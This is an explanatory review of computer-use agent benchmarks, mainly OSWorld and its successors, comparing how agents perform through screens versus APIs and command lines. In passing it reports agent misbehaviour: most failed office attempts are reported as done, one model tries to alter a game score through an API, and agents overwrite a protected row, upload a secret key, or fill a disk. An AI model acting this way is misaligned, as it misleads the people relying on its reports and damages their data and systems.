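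Complex visual files are still difficult for more recent models. Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (November 2026) presented 200 tasks that Google DeepMind developed. Agents produce reports, spreadsheets and marked-up images from architectural drawings, engineering diagrams and clinical scans. They can run code and view images, and a language model grades the results against about 70 criteria per task. On the harder criteria, Claude Fable 5.2 earned 57% of the credit and Gemini 4 Carbon 54%.

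Looking at an image more often doesn't necessarily improve a model's answers. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) has 161 questions about scientific images, which each model attempted three times. Gemini 4 Carbon led, answering 64% of them correctly all three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59% on the same measure, although Claude made 3.6 times as many tool calls as GPT.

An agent with code tools may also use another program to analyze an image instead of interpreting it directly. *MarrBench* (2026) prevents this in tasks such as drawing the outline of an object. The agent looks at the picture and writes a program that draws the outline, and the benchmark then runs that program in a container without the picture. All ten models tested scored higher on getting the result roughly right than on matching exact pixels, by between 14.0 and 36.4 points. The models could often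 locate something approximately but couldn't trace it accurately.

### Longer tasks on more sites

By November 2026, the best agents on WebArena-Pro were GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex harness and Claude Opus 5.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, which each completed 62.3% of the tasks within 50 browser actions. The tasks are harder than a random sample would be, because the designers discarded any that a test agent solved at the first attempt. Both agents scored 64.3% on tasks with only text and still images and 57.0% on those with audio or video, so many of their failures did not involve audio or video.

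GPT-6.1 Sol did worse on tasks that combined applications, completing 52.1% of the tasks on two or more sites and 67.2% of those on a single site. Scores also depended on the harness. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 30.3% of all tasks in a simple browser harness that gave it direct access to video and audio, and 48.0% in OpenCode, a harness for coding agents that provided transcripts and frames.

Odysseys tests much longer tasks on live sites. Jang and colleagues asked 248 people in Britain and the United States to label tasks in their own browsing histories. They combined related tasks into longer ones and added others that they or GPT-5.4 had written, for a total of 200. In one, the agent must plan a trip to all 30 Major League Baseball stadiums, with a game, transport, accommodation and local food at each stop.

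A single verdict on such a long attempt is unreliable, so a language model checks about six requirements separately. For 120 attempts by Claude Opus 4.6, this method agreed with people in 92.6% of cases on whether the agent had met every requirement, compared with 75.2% for a model that judged the whole attempt at once.

| Model | Easy (45 tasks) | Medium (46) | Hard (109) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
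| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.8% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 80.0% | 58.7% | 3.7% | 33.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% | 1.8% | 31.0% |

These results are from April 2026, and newer models would probably do better. The 100-step limit also lowered Opus 4.6's results. The model reached the limit on 39% of the tasks and completed many more tasks when allowed 200 steps. With the 100-step limit, one task took about half an hour and cost $2.50.

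The worst failures were in planning. Opus 4.6 earned no credit on 12 tasks, and in six of them it kept collecting information and never produced the document the user wanted. GPT-5.4 earned no credit on seven tasks, and in four of them it wrote a detailed and correct plan but stopped after a few steps. On the baseball trip, both models got stuck early. A test of single clicks would not reveal these problems, but a long task in an API-only setting might.

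### Office work seen only as screenshots

To test whether clicking itself holds agents back, researchers need tasks that agents can only do through the screen. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 such tasks in Excel, Word and PowerPoint for the web. The agent sees only screenshots and uses clicks, keystrokes and basic browser controls, with no accessibility tree or direct access to the files. It can't read a spreadsheet from the page source, because Office draws much of its interface as an image.

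In a simple example, the agent must enter the June total in cell C5 and save the file. A program then checks that C5 in the saved file contains 200 and that other cells have no unwanted changes. It gives partial credit for each correct item, and grading doesn't use a language model. Most tasks allow 120 turns, and each has a two-hour limit.

GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. These scores are averages that include partial credit, so they aren't the share of tasks completed perfectly. Nearly all the losses came from two tasks that require following a drawn line. On the other 50 tasks, Opus scored 100% and the other three at least 99.5%. Opus therefore lost about half the credit on the two line tasks, which make up less than 4% of the total. Tracing a line depends on the kind of precise perception that was also weak in *MarrBench*.

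Artificial Analysis then gave the models the same instructions and files, but with tools for running code and viewing images instead of a browser. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher and cost a half to a third as much. An attempt by Terra cost $0.087 instead of $0.17, and one by Opus cost $0.94 instead of $2.90. This comparison may slightly favour the browser, because some of the instructions name Office commands such as Cut. On a separate set of 25 long banking tasks, code tools reduced the cost by about 80% for Terra and 90% for the smaller GPT-6 Luna.

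The researchers also examined why seven of the models lost points. Misreading the screen caused between 48% and 100% of each model's losses. Terra, Sol, Opus, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. Trying again would have fixed only some of the mistakes, because for four models, including Terra and Haiku, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong every time.

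These results are strong evidence that clicking is not the main obstacle, at least for leading models in common office programs. A model can choose the right cell but enter the wrong number because it misread a chart. A text-only test would miss this error if its prompt supplied the correct number. But the scores also show that such errors are now rare on ordinary office tasks, so a text-only test would miss few of them.

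Agents seldom reported the errors. Of 400 finished attempts that lost points, 349 reported the work as done without naming any limitation. The instructions asked the model to finish once it believed the work was complete, so in most of these cases the agent probably believed, wrongly, that it had succeeded. Working through screens is probably not the only cause, because most failed attempts in Microsoft's ThinkingBox, where agents only call functions, also ended normally.

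In *Computer use is far from solved* (July 2026), the start-up Steelman Labs takes the opposite view of clicking, arguing that agents mostly avoid the interface and spend a great deal of computation working around it. Jang and colleagues saw some of this behaviour. In 23 attempts, GPT-5.4 read stock and size information from the source code of product pages that had failed to load properly. Agents in the office study couldn't read the documents this way and still did almost perfectly. Steelman Labs also objects that benchmarks are tidier than real software. The office study doesn't answer this, because Excel, Word and PowerPoint are familiar and stable, and an agent might click less accurately in an unusual program.

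An agent that controls Office well also isn't necessarily good at office work. Artificial Analysis based its banking tasks on AA-Briefcase, a benchmark of long projects with thousands of emails, chat messages, transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. Meeting every criterion is a much stricter measure than average partial credit, but even with partial credit, no model scored above 50% on 31 of the 91 tasks.

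## Tests on a full desktop computer

In the office study, agents could use only three programs in a browser. On a full desktop, an agent can open any installed program, move files between programs and type commands into a terminal. This makes the test more realistic, but the designer has less control over how the agent does the work. For example, an agent may edit a spreadsheet through the terminal instead of clicking on its cells.

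### How OSWorld runs a task

OSWorld, the desktop test by Xie and colleagues, runs on a virtual machine, a complete computer simulated in software. It has 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, in programs such as the LibreOffice office suite, the image editor GIMP and the Chrome browser. Researchers often leave out eight tasks that depend on Google Drive, which leaves 361. An attempt goes like this:

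1. The software restores the machine to a saved state and follows the task's configuration file, which may copy files onto the machine or open programs. For one task, it opens a presentation in LibreOffice.
2. The agent receives an instruction: "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."
3. The agent receives a screenshot, the accessibility tree or both.
4. The agent writes a line of Python that moves the mouse or presses keys, such as `pyautogui.click(612, 388)`. The machine runs it, and the agent gets a new observation, and so on until the attempt ends.
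5. The software does any finishing work the task needs, such as saving an open document.
6. A script fetches the relevant file or setting and compares it with the target.

The script does not check how the agent completed the task. About 8% of the tasks are impossible because the program lacks a necessary feature, and the agent passes these by declaring them infeasible.

Most OSWorld tasks are short. Abhyankar and colleagues built OSWorld-Human by recording how people solve the tasks, and counted the clicks, text entries and keyboard commands each task requires. The median was six, according to Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed OSWorld. Filling the background layer of an open image with green, for example, takes six actions. About 12% of the tasks need more than 20. One of the longest, marking multiple-choice exams and entering the results in a spreadsheet, takes 104.

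### From 12% to 86%

People completed 72.36% of the tasks, while the best model in 2024 completed 12.24%. Xie and colleagues attributed the models' failures mainly to poor visual grounding and a lack of knowledge about how the programs worked. In July 2025 the team behind the benchmark, XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, released a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified after addressing more than 300 problems. The team also runs other developers' agents and publishes the results. Yutori, a company with its own computer-use model, keeps a copy of those results. Its *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) gives these scores for Anthropic's models with a limit of 100 steps.

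| Date of result | Model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.4% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% |
| March 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.1% |
| August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 83.4% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 86.0% |

The highest score on the leaderboard in August was 90.2%. The agent that achieved it, made by the company Intelligence Indeed, could also run code. R&D World (2026) collected similar scores from developers' own documents, 85.0% for Fable 5 and 78.7% for GPT-5.5.

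Part of the rise in scores since 2024 comes from allowing agents more steps. Sonnet 4.5 completed 42.9% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps, as in the original experiments, and 62.9% with a limit of 100. Each result in the table comes from a single run. With 361 tasks, the sampling error is about two percentage points, so Fable 5's lead of about nine tasks over Opus 5 could be due to chance.

A score above 72% also doesn't mean that a model uses a computer better than people do. The people in the 2024 test were college students, and some were probably learning unfamiliar programs during the test. They also worked on the original tasks, which XLANG Lab later corrected.

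### How much of the score comes from using the screen

Epoch AI wrote its review when the best models scored almost 70%. One author inspected and classified every task, and another checked a random sample.

They found that about 15% of the tasks need only a terminal. In one, the user wants to force a frozen program to quit from the command line. In another, the agent has to install a code editor extension, which takes one typed command. For another 30%, the agent can replace much of the intended clicking with a script. To fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, for example, the agent needs the screen to find out which file is open, but a few lines of Python can do the rest.

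Agents do take this route. Models with code tools scored considerably higher on the official board than those that only used the GUI, and Claude Sonnet 4 installed Python packages for a spreadsheet task even though its harness had no code tool. An agent with a mouse and keyboard can always open a terminal window and type. (OSWorld-MCP, a variant of the benchmark, openly adds MCP tools.)

In principle, then, an agent could score about 45% with very little GUI skill. But to score 86%, Fable 5 must have passed about three quarters of the tasks that need the screen (41 of the remaining 55 percentage points), even if it passed every task in the 45%. This bound is rough because XLANG Lab has kept editing the tasks. Still, the scriptable tasks are more reason to doubt the middling scores of 2025 than the best scores of 2026.

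About 10% of the tasks had serious errors. In one, the answer key gives a median price of 24.93, but Epoch AI calculated 25.27. A task about hire cars at Boston's airport gives only the pickup and return dates, but the grading script also requires both times to be noon. Other scripts are too lenient. In one task, the user wants to zoom out a little because a spreadsheet's cells are too big, and the script accepts any lower zoom level, including 10%, which is too small to read.

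About another 10% of the tasks depend on live web data. One is to find the cheapest hotel in New York next weekend. Its script looks for elements at exact positions in TripAdvisor's page code, so a redesign of the site would make the task impossible to pass.

Many instructions are also ambiguous. In one task, the agent must align "the first textbox" on three slides. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it, and on two of the slides several boxes are grouped together. Epoch AI's two reviewers disagreed about whether the instruction was clear enough. An agent that guesses wrong fails the task even if it can operate the program well.

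These problems also make it hard to compare scores over time. The July 2025 release changed most of the instructions, and XLANG Lab had changed another 10% by the time of the review. If a correction makes an impossible task possible, scores rise even if the models haven't improved. The last few points at the top of the scale may depend more on faulty scripts than on the models' ability.

### Windows, Macs and phones

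OSWorld's main tasks all run on Linux, which few office workers use. It has 43 extra Windows tasks, but researchers need an activated copy of Windows to run them. Other teams have built environments for other operating systems. *macOSWorld* (2025) has 230 tasks in 30 Mac programs and tests agents in five languages. The paper also lists WindowsAgentArena, with 154 tasks on Windows, and AndroidWorld, with 116 tasks on an emulated Android phone. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), specialised agents can complete nearly all of AndroidWorld's simpler, single-app tasks.

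Agents' Last Exam is the most ambitious of these tests, with more than 1,000 professional tasks on Windows and Linux. But only about a third of its public tasks list a graphical program as the main tool, so its scores are an even weaker measure of how well agents use graphical interfaces than OSWorld's are.

### OSWorld 2.0: an afternoon of work

By early 2026, scores on OSWorld were close to the ceiling, and XLANG Lab replaced its short tasks with long ones. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) describes 108 workflows that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with two minutes for the old tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls per task, up from about 30. To keep the tests repeatable, the researchers built private copies of 31 web services, including email, a bank and a team chat.

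In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim for the user by reading the company's guidelines and filling in a clumsy web form. A screenshot of an Airbnb receipt shows several amounts, only one of which is correct. The charges are in a bank account, and the employee's identification number appears only in an old claim. While the agent works, a new email changes one of the facts. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so the agent has to ask the simulated user, who answers from a fixed set of facts.

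A script checks the final state of the machine at an average of 27 points per task. Language models judge some of them, such as whether an email is appropriate, but these account for only 11.5% of the total score. Let $c_{ij}$ be 1 if the agent passes checkpoint $j$ of task $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $w_{ij}$ be the checkpoint's weight, with the weights in each task adding up to 1. The two scores over $N$ tasks are then

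$$\text{full} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_j c_{ij}, \qquad \text{partial} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_j w_{ij}\,c_{ij}$$

A claim with one wrong account code gets no credit for full completion but may get most of the partial credit. In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), Mengqi Yuan of XLANG Lab said that each item's weight reflects its importance and difficulty. The script doesn't check the order of the work, so an agent can get an early step wrong and still earn credit for a later one.

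The table shows the results at release in June 2026, with a limit of 500 steps. The last column is the cost of an attempt divided by the full-completion rate.

| Model | Full completion | Partial credit | Cost per attempt | Cost per completed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | $72 | about $350 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.2% | 48.9% | $34 | about $185 |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | $26 | about $195 |
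| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | $22 | about $270 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | $2 | about $50 |

The best model completed about 22 of the 108 tasks. MiniMax M3 has a low cost in the last column, but it completed only about five tasks, probably among the easier ones. The Opus models and GPT-5.5 could send several actions at once. Without that option, Opus 4.8's completion rate fell to 18.5%.

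Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 earned similar partial credit on the tasks they didn't complete, averaging 43% and 42% respectively. Opus was ahead overall because it finished more tasks.

Longer tasks were harder. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 completed 20% to 24% of the tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes, and no model in the comparison completed any that take more than 163 minutes. Many short tasks were hard too. Among those that take a person under half an hour, agents averaged more than 70% of the credit on one in nine and less than 30% on four in nine. The researchers attribute this to demands that people hardly notice, such as closing a moving pop-up or checking an edited video by watching it.

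### Full completion and partial credit since June

Scores rose quickly over the summer, but developers usually advertise scores that include partial credit. OpenAI's 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra is a partial score on a subset of the tasks that OpenAI calls offline. In *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, Cross (2026) mistakenly treats a 73% partial score for Simular's agent Sai as a success rate, and concludes that agents could handle about three quarters of the tasks without human help. According to Steel, which tracks published scores, Sai fully completed 28.25% of the tasks.

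The table below combines Steel's list with figures from Anthropic's September announcement, as reproduced by Vellum, a software company.

| System | Who ran the test | Full completion | Partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | XLANG Lab | 20.6% | 54.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Snorkel AI | 27.3% | 62.7% |
| Sai | Simular | 28.3% | 73.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | Meta | 32.0% | 66.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 36.1% | 72.9% |
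| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 39.6% | 75.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 41.7% | 77.9% |

Sai and Fable 5 have almost the same partial score, but Fable 5's full-completion rate is eight percentage points higher, so readers can't infer one measure from the other. Epoch AI charts only full completion on its OSWorld 2.0 page and includes partial credit in the page's data file.

Small differences in this table mean little. XLANG Lab changed some tasks and their grading in August, and Anthropic made further changes for its Fable 5.1 run. Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard lists two results for Opus 5 at maximum effort, 44.3% and 31.4% full completion, with no explanation for the difference. That gap is larger than the one between Sai and Opus 5 in the table.

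In November, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a partial score of 89.3% on the offline part of a newer version, OSWorld 2.1. The same table gives 83.5% for Fable 5.1, about six points above its earlier score of 77.9%, and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra, about seven points above its earlier score. Much of the apparent jump from 77.9% to 89.3% therefore came with the change of test, and Fable 5.2 improved on Fable 5.1 by about six points. Anthropic's table doesn't include full-completion scores.

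### What went wrong in the long tasks

XLANG Lab's researchers read the recorded attempts and concluded that most agents could click and write code well enough but lost track of the task. Some forgot explicit constraints in the instruction, such as a file format or naming rule. Others read a number early on but no longer had it when they needed it hundreds of steps later.

Agents also missed information that arrived while they worked. In the purchase-order task, chat messages change the rules and then correct the change. Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet in order but missed a colleague's approval of one purchase. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code instead of using the spreadsheet program and overwrote a protected row.

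When information was missing, agents tended to guess instead of asking the simulated user. In one task, agents must fill in a visa form for which the user hasn't supplied all the financial evidence, and weaker agents submitted it incomplete. Only six of the 108 tasks were designed to test whether agents ask, so this finding is less well supported than the others.

Finally, agents skipped checks. On the expense claim, an agent might read the rules, compare the bank charges and submit the form without noticing that a field was wrong. Every model spent less than 7% of its effort on recovering from mistakes. The agents left most of the tasks unfinished, so the low figure probably doesn't mean that they made few mistakes.

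All four of these failures can also happen without a screen. An agent that works through an API can forget a rule, ignore a message or submit a form unchecked, and ThinkingBox found many unnoticed errors in that setting. Other failures in OSWorld 2.0 do depend on perception. On a hotel booking site, a pop-up keeps moving while the agent thinks, so the agent clicks where the close button used to be. In an engineering task, agents read the dimensions from a drawing and built a bracket that looked right but had the wrong geometry. The pop-up task is one of only six in its group, but 45 tasks require precise visual or spatial work.

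XLANG Lab reports safety separately from completion, so an agent that fully completes a task may still have done damage. One agent uploaded a project and a secret key to a code-hosting site. Another noticed that the machine had 398 MB of free space and downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway, which filled the disk.

### Is computer use solved?

Steelman Labs and Artificial Analysis give opposite answers in the titles of their articles, and both have something to gain. Steelman Labs is developing a computer-use model that separates planning from fast mouse control, so it benefits if the usual design looks like a dead end. Artificial Analysis, whose business is comparing models, has no agent to promote, but a striking verdict brings it attention. The parties that publish OSWorld 2.0 scores also have interests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Simular sell agents, and Simular helped create the benchmark. Snorkel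 AI, a data company, supported the benchmark with a grant and gains if difficult tests remain in demand.

Steelman Labs began with the 20.6% completion rate, which newer models had doubled within about two months. Its argument about how agents work has held up better. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 searched the site's code for the address of its internal API and sent the reservation there directly. In a game, Opus 4.7 tried to change its score through the API instead of playing. Steelman Labs writes that agents bypassed the interface in most tasks. XLANG Lab itself counted bypasses in about a third of 216 attempts by these two models, though it may have used a narrower definition. GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, API calls and files.

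An agent that bypasses the screen may still be able to use it. Steelman Labs argues that clicking would be cheaper, but in the office study code tools were cheaper than the browser. Steelman Labs' stronger evidence is WebGames, a set of simple web tasks that need quick reactions and good mouse control. People complete more than 95% of them, while models complete far fewer. An agent that thinks for several seconds between looking and acting will have trouble with anything that moves, however well it reasons. However, probably not much paid work involves moving targets.

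Artificial Analysis has the stronger argument about short tasks in familiar programs. Its researchers looked for ways to make their office tasks harder and found none that would fairly separate the top models on browser use. Scores on OSWorld-Verified also support its argument, although they leave some room for improvement. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) grades the intermediate goals of such tasks, and Opus 5 scored 75.7% on it, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld.

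Agents still can't reliably complete tasks that take a person an hour or more. In the best run on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, Opus 5 left more than half of the tasks incomplete or partly wrong. Faster and more accurate clicking would help with some of these, but it wouldn't make an agent remember a naming rule or check a form before submitting it.

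## The same task through an API and through a screen

In 2025 Claude Sonnet 4 completed 78.95% of the tasks in LiveMCPBench, where agents call functions on MCP servers, and 41.4% of those in OSWorld-Verified, where they operate a desktop. Working through a screen may explain little of this gap of almost 38 points, since Sonnet 4's score rose by only 3.2 points when Jia, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *OSWorld-MCP*, gave it ready-made tools for OSWorld's own tasks.

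LiveMCPBench and OSWorld differ in their tasks and graders as well as their interfaces, so researchers can't isolate the effect of the interface by comparing scores from the two benchmarks. To measure that effect, they have to run the same tasks through both an API and a screen.

### What a matched comparison holds fixed

| What can differ | How it distorts the comparison |
|---|---|
| Tasks | One set may be easier or shorter |
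| Starting state | One agent may have to find a file that the other receives at the start |
| Grader | A lenient judge may pass work that a strict script fails |
| Model and harness | A newer model or better software around it may make up for a worse interface |
| Permitted actions | An agent in the "GUI" group may do the work in a terminal |
| Available operations | The program's menus may offer something that its functions don't |

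A matched design keeps the first three the same and, ideally, the model and harness too. Let $x_i$ be 1 if the agent passes task $i$ through the screen and 0 if it fails, and let $y_i$ be the same for structured calls. The effect of the interface over $N$ tasks is then

$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i - y_i)$$

Tasks that the agent passes both ways, or fails both ways, cancel out. Only tasks with different results affect $d$.

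The last two rows of the table are harder to control because actions and operations partly define an interface. Researchers can forbid the terminal, but then they measure an agent under an unusual restriction. They can give both interfaces the same operations, but somebody has to build the missing ones.

### 440 tasks with one grader

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these comparisons in *GUI vs. CLI*. They started from OpenComputer, a collection of desktop tasks with scripts that check the result, and chose 18 programs that also had command-line "skills" in an existing project called CLI-Anything. A skill is a package of commands for one program, and might include a command that adds a labelled shape to a diagram.

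OpenComputer's instructions specified which menus to open, so the researchers rewrote them to describe only the outcome. In one task, the agent must create three audio tracks named Drums, Bass and Synth, in that order, and save the project. The researchers also removed tasks that made sense through only one interface and added others to restore the balance. The final 440 tasks fall into 12 categories, from spreadsheets to 3D design.

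The GUI agent saw screenshots and could use only the mouse and keyboard, and it was not allowed to open a terminal, even by clicking on one. The command-line agent could use the shell to read files and to look up and run skill commands, but it had to make every change through the skills or the commands recommended in them. If no suitable command existed, it had to declare the task infeasible. Zhou and colleagues imposed these rules through the agents' prompts, so compliance depended on the agents.

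GPT-5.4 was the best GUI agent and passed 59.1% of the tasks. The best command-line agent, GPT-5.5, passed 48.2%. That comparison understates the advantage of the screen, because GPT-5.5 is the newer model and had no GUI run. Three models worked through both interfaces:

| Model | GUI | Command line | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 34.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 31.6 points |
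| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 23.9 points |

These differences are the opposite of what one would expect if operating a screen were the main obstacle for agents. The interface may not be the only cause, though, because the command-line agents ran in Codex and Claude Code, two harnesses built for programming. The command-line agents were much faster. GPT-5.5 took about three minutes per task through the command line, while GPT-5.4 took more than seven and a half minutes through the GUI.

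The same script graded both agents, but it wasn't always neutral between them. One task is to make a sphere labeled "Planet" in FreeCAD, a 3D design program. FreeCAD gives each object an internal name as well as a label, and a sphere added through the menus automatically gets the internal name "Sphere". The command-line agent made a sphere whose internal name was "Planet". It failed every check on the object because the script looked for the internal name "Sphere", although the instruction never mentioned internal names. Another task favored the command-line agent. The goal is to blur the background in Zoom, but the instruction describes the change as new values in a configuration file, which the GUI agent was forbidden to edit directly.

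### Adding the missing commands

Zhou and colleagues suspected that the skills were incomplete, so they had GPT-5.5 compare each check in the grading scripts with the skills' code. The skills could reliably satisfy only 37.6% of the checks. GPT-5.5 could still pass 48.2% of the tasks, because some checks matter to many tasks and others to few. GPT-5.5 then repaired or added commands until the skills could satisfy every check, and tested them against the real grading scripts.

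With the repaired skills, GPT-5.5 passed 69.3% of the tasks, ten percentage points more than GPT-5.4 had through the GUI. The table shows some of the categories.

| Category | GPT-5.4, GUI | GPT-5.5, original skills | GPT-5.5, repaired skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes and references | 42.9% | 22.4% | 81.6% |
| Audio | 73.5% | 42.9% | 81.6% |
| Graphics debugging | 51.2% | 9.8% | 48.8% |
| Presentations | 78.1% | 46.9% | 65.6% |
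| Documents | 51.3% | 64.1% | 56.4% |
| Spreadsheets | 61.1% | 47.2% | 41.7% |
| Web | 88.2% | 35.3% | 35.3% |
| All 440 tasks | 59.1% | 48.2% | 69.3% |

The 69.3% is an upper bound on what better skills would have achieved for this agent, because whoever repaired the skills had read the grader. Only a developer who knew that the grading script checks for an object named "Sphere" would have a reason to make the command use that name. Commands written without access to the grading scripts would probably leave some gaps, and the repaired ones may not help with new tasks. A command-line agent with a more capable model could still score above 69.3%.

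The losses in documents and spreadsheets were three and two tasks respectively, so they may be chance. On the 17 web tasks, GPT-5.5 passed 6 both before and after the repair, whereas GPT-5.4 passed 15 through the browser window. Having a command for every check was evidently not enough for these tasks.

The overall ranking also depends on the mix of tasks. Even with the original skills, GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4's GUI agent in visual design, 3D design, documents and game development. One diagram task requires drawing four pages of labelled boxes and arrows. Every command-line agent passed by adding the boxes and connections directly, while every GUI agent failed. In the recorded attempts, the GUI agents ran out of steps with most of the pages unfinished. A benchmark with more diagrams and fewer audio projects might have put the command line ahead from the start.

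### Why the attempts failed

The researchers read 80 failed attempts by the best agent in each group and assigned each failure one main cause. For the command-line agent, 93.8% of the failures came from skills that lacked a necessary command or didn't work as documented. For example, when the agent tried to rename four objects in a FreeCAD file, the skill crashed because it couldn't read FreeCAD's own file format. In another task, the Audacity skill had no command for the program's preferences, so the agent changed the wrong setting, one with a plausible name.

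Missing commands probably matter less than these labels suggest. If repairing the skills had fixed 93.8% of the failures, GPT-5.5 would have passed about 97% of the tasks. Instead, it gained 93 tasks, about 41% of the 228 it had failed. Many attempts that stopped at a missing command would presumably have failed later for another reason, which a single label can't show.

In 61.3% of its failures, the GUI agent carried out the procedure wrongly, such as by doing steps in the wrong order, skipping a confirmation or stopping early. In the other 38.7%, it couldn't find the right menu or control, or changed the wrong one. Some agents also failed to check their work. One correctly created three labels in Audacity, clicked through the export window and declared the task finished, but the exported file didn't exist.

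An agent might fail to find a control because it misreads the screen or because it doesn't know the program. Zhou and colleagues tested the second explanation on 176 tasks by telling GPT-5.4 exactly which menus to open and what to confirm. The model became about 20% faster, but its pass rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of one task. Not knowing the menus explains very little of the failure rate. The remaining failures could come from misread screens, misplaced clicks, lost track of progress or faulty checks, and the experiment doesn't separate these causes.

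### A GUI group with access to a shell

*MCPWorld* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 201 tasks in ten open-source programs, including the code editor VS Code and the 3D program Blender. It used the same model and harness in all three conditions: GUI tools only, each program's MCP tools only, and both together.

MCPWorld attaches its checks to the programs' internal code so that it can grade all three groups in the same way. If the task is to pause a program at a certain line while debugging it, MCPWorld detects when the editor pauses and reads the line from the editor's memory, regardless of how the agent got there. A screenshot might come too early or too late, and no saved file records the pause.

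| Tasks by number of steps a person needs in the GUI | GUI tools | MCP tools only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 (73 tasks) | 90.41% | 63.01% | 90.41% |
| 5 to 10 (83) | 72.29% | 51.81% | 74.70% |
| More than 10 (45) | 35.56% | 40.00% | 51.11% |
| All 201 tasks | 70.65% | 53.23% | 75.12% |

When the agent had only MCP tools, missing functions again caused many of its failures (48%). Yan and colleagues attributed nearly all of the rest to limited reasoning.

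Yan and colleagues' "GUI-Only" group could also run shell commands, which they suggest is one reason their agent scored so much higher than agents in earlier desktop tests. As in OSWorld, where agents can take shortcuts through a terminal, the 70.65% score therefore measures more than skill with the GUI. The study compares an agent that has a screen and a general-purpose shell with an agent that has whatever functions the programs' MCP servers happened to offer.

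The results for long tasks are suggestive but rest on few cases. Agents completed two more of the 45 tasks with MCP tools than with GUI tools. With both, they completed seven more than with GUI tools alone, probably because one call can replace a long series of clicks. The five-minute limit on each attempt caused nearly a fifth of the failures with GUI tools and none of those with MCP tools only. A longer limit might have reduced the advantage of adding MCP tools.

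### Two interfaces with the same operations

Incomplete functions affect both of these comparisons. Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) avoided the problem in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists* by building the software themselves. They wanted to show that an agent trained to use computers can also guide a robot or explore a building if a program shows it the scene and provides controls. They wrote programs for four competitions and gave each program a GUI and a text API with the same operations. In each comparison, the same Gemini Flash model used both interfaces.

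| Task | API | GUI |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a described place in a 3D building | 83.9 | 85.2 |
| Find a destination by talking to a guide | 67.4 | 63.4 |
| Mark an object's usable part, such as a drawer handle, in a 3D scan | 26.7 | 28.1 |
| Outline described objects in a video | 95.8 | 94.6 |

All scores are out of 100, but each task has its own measure, so scores are comparable only within a row. The two interfaces scored within four points of each other, and each led on two tasks. Aggarwal and Welleck used subsets of the validation tasks, so differences this small could be due to chance.

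This November 2026 result is good evidence that a current model loses little by clicking a button instead of calling the equivalent function. It is weaker evidence about reading a screen, because the tasks are visual through either interface. An agent that marks a drawer handle through an API still has to recognise the handle. The researchers also designed the programs for agents, with clear controls and keyboard shortcuts, and ordinary software is often less convenient.

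Aggarwal and Welleck support their result with a stronger claim, that the best agents now do at least as well through GUIs as through APIs. They cite ApprenticeBench, which NeoCognition published on its own blog in 2026, but don't give its scores, models or tasks. The claim fits their own four comparisons, but it shouldn't count as separate confirmation without those details.

### Agents that can choose

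Outside experiments, an agent doesn't have to use only one interface. *OSWorld-MCP* adds 158 tools to OSWorld and lets the agent choose between a tool and a GUI action at every step. To install an extension in VS Code, for example, the agent can click through at least four steps or make one tool call.

Jia and colleagues collected 192 tools from existing MCP servers. They got another 72 by having OpenAI's o3 solve OSWorld tasks with code and turning the successful solutions into tools. Reviewers then removed duplicates and tools useful for only one task. They judged that 250 of the 361 tasks could be done more efficiently with at least one of the tools. The table shows results with a limit of 50 steps, averaged over three runs.

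| Agent | GUI only | GUI and tools | Change on the 250 tasks with a useful tool | Change on the other 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | +18.2 points | −0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | +18.0 | +4.1 |
| Qwen3-VL | 33.8% | 39.1% | +5.1 | +5.8 |
| Seed1.5-VL | 34.0% | 38.4% | +4.9 | +3.4 |
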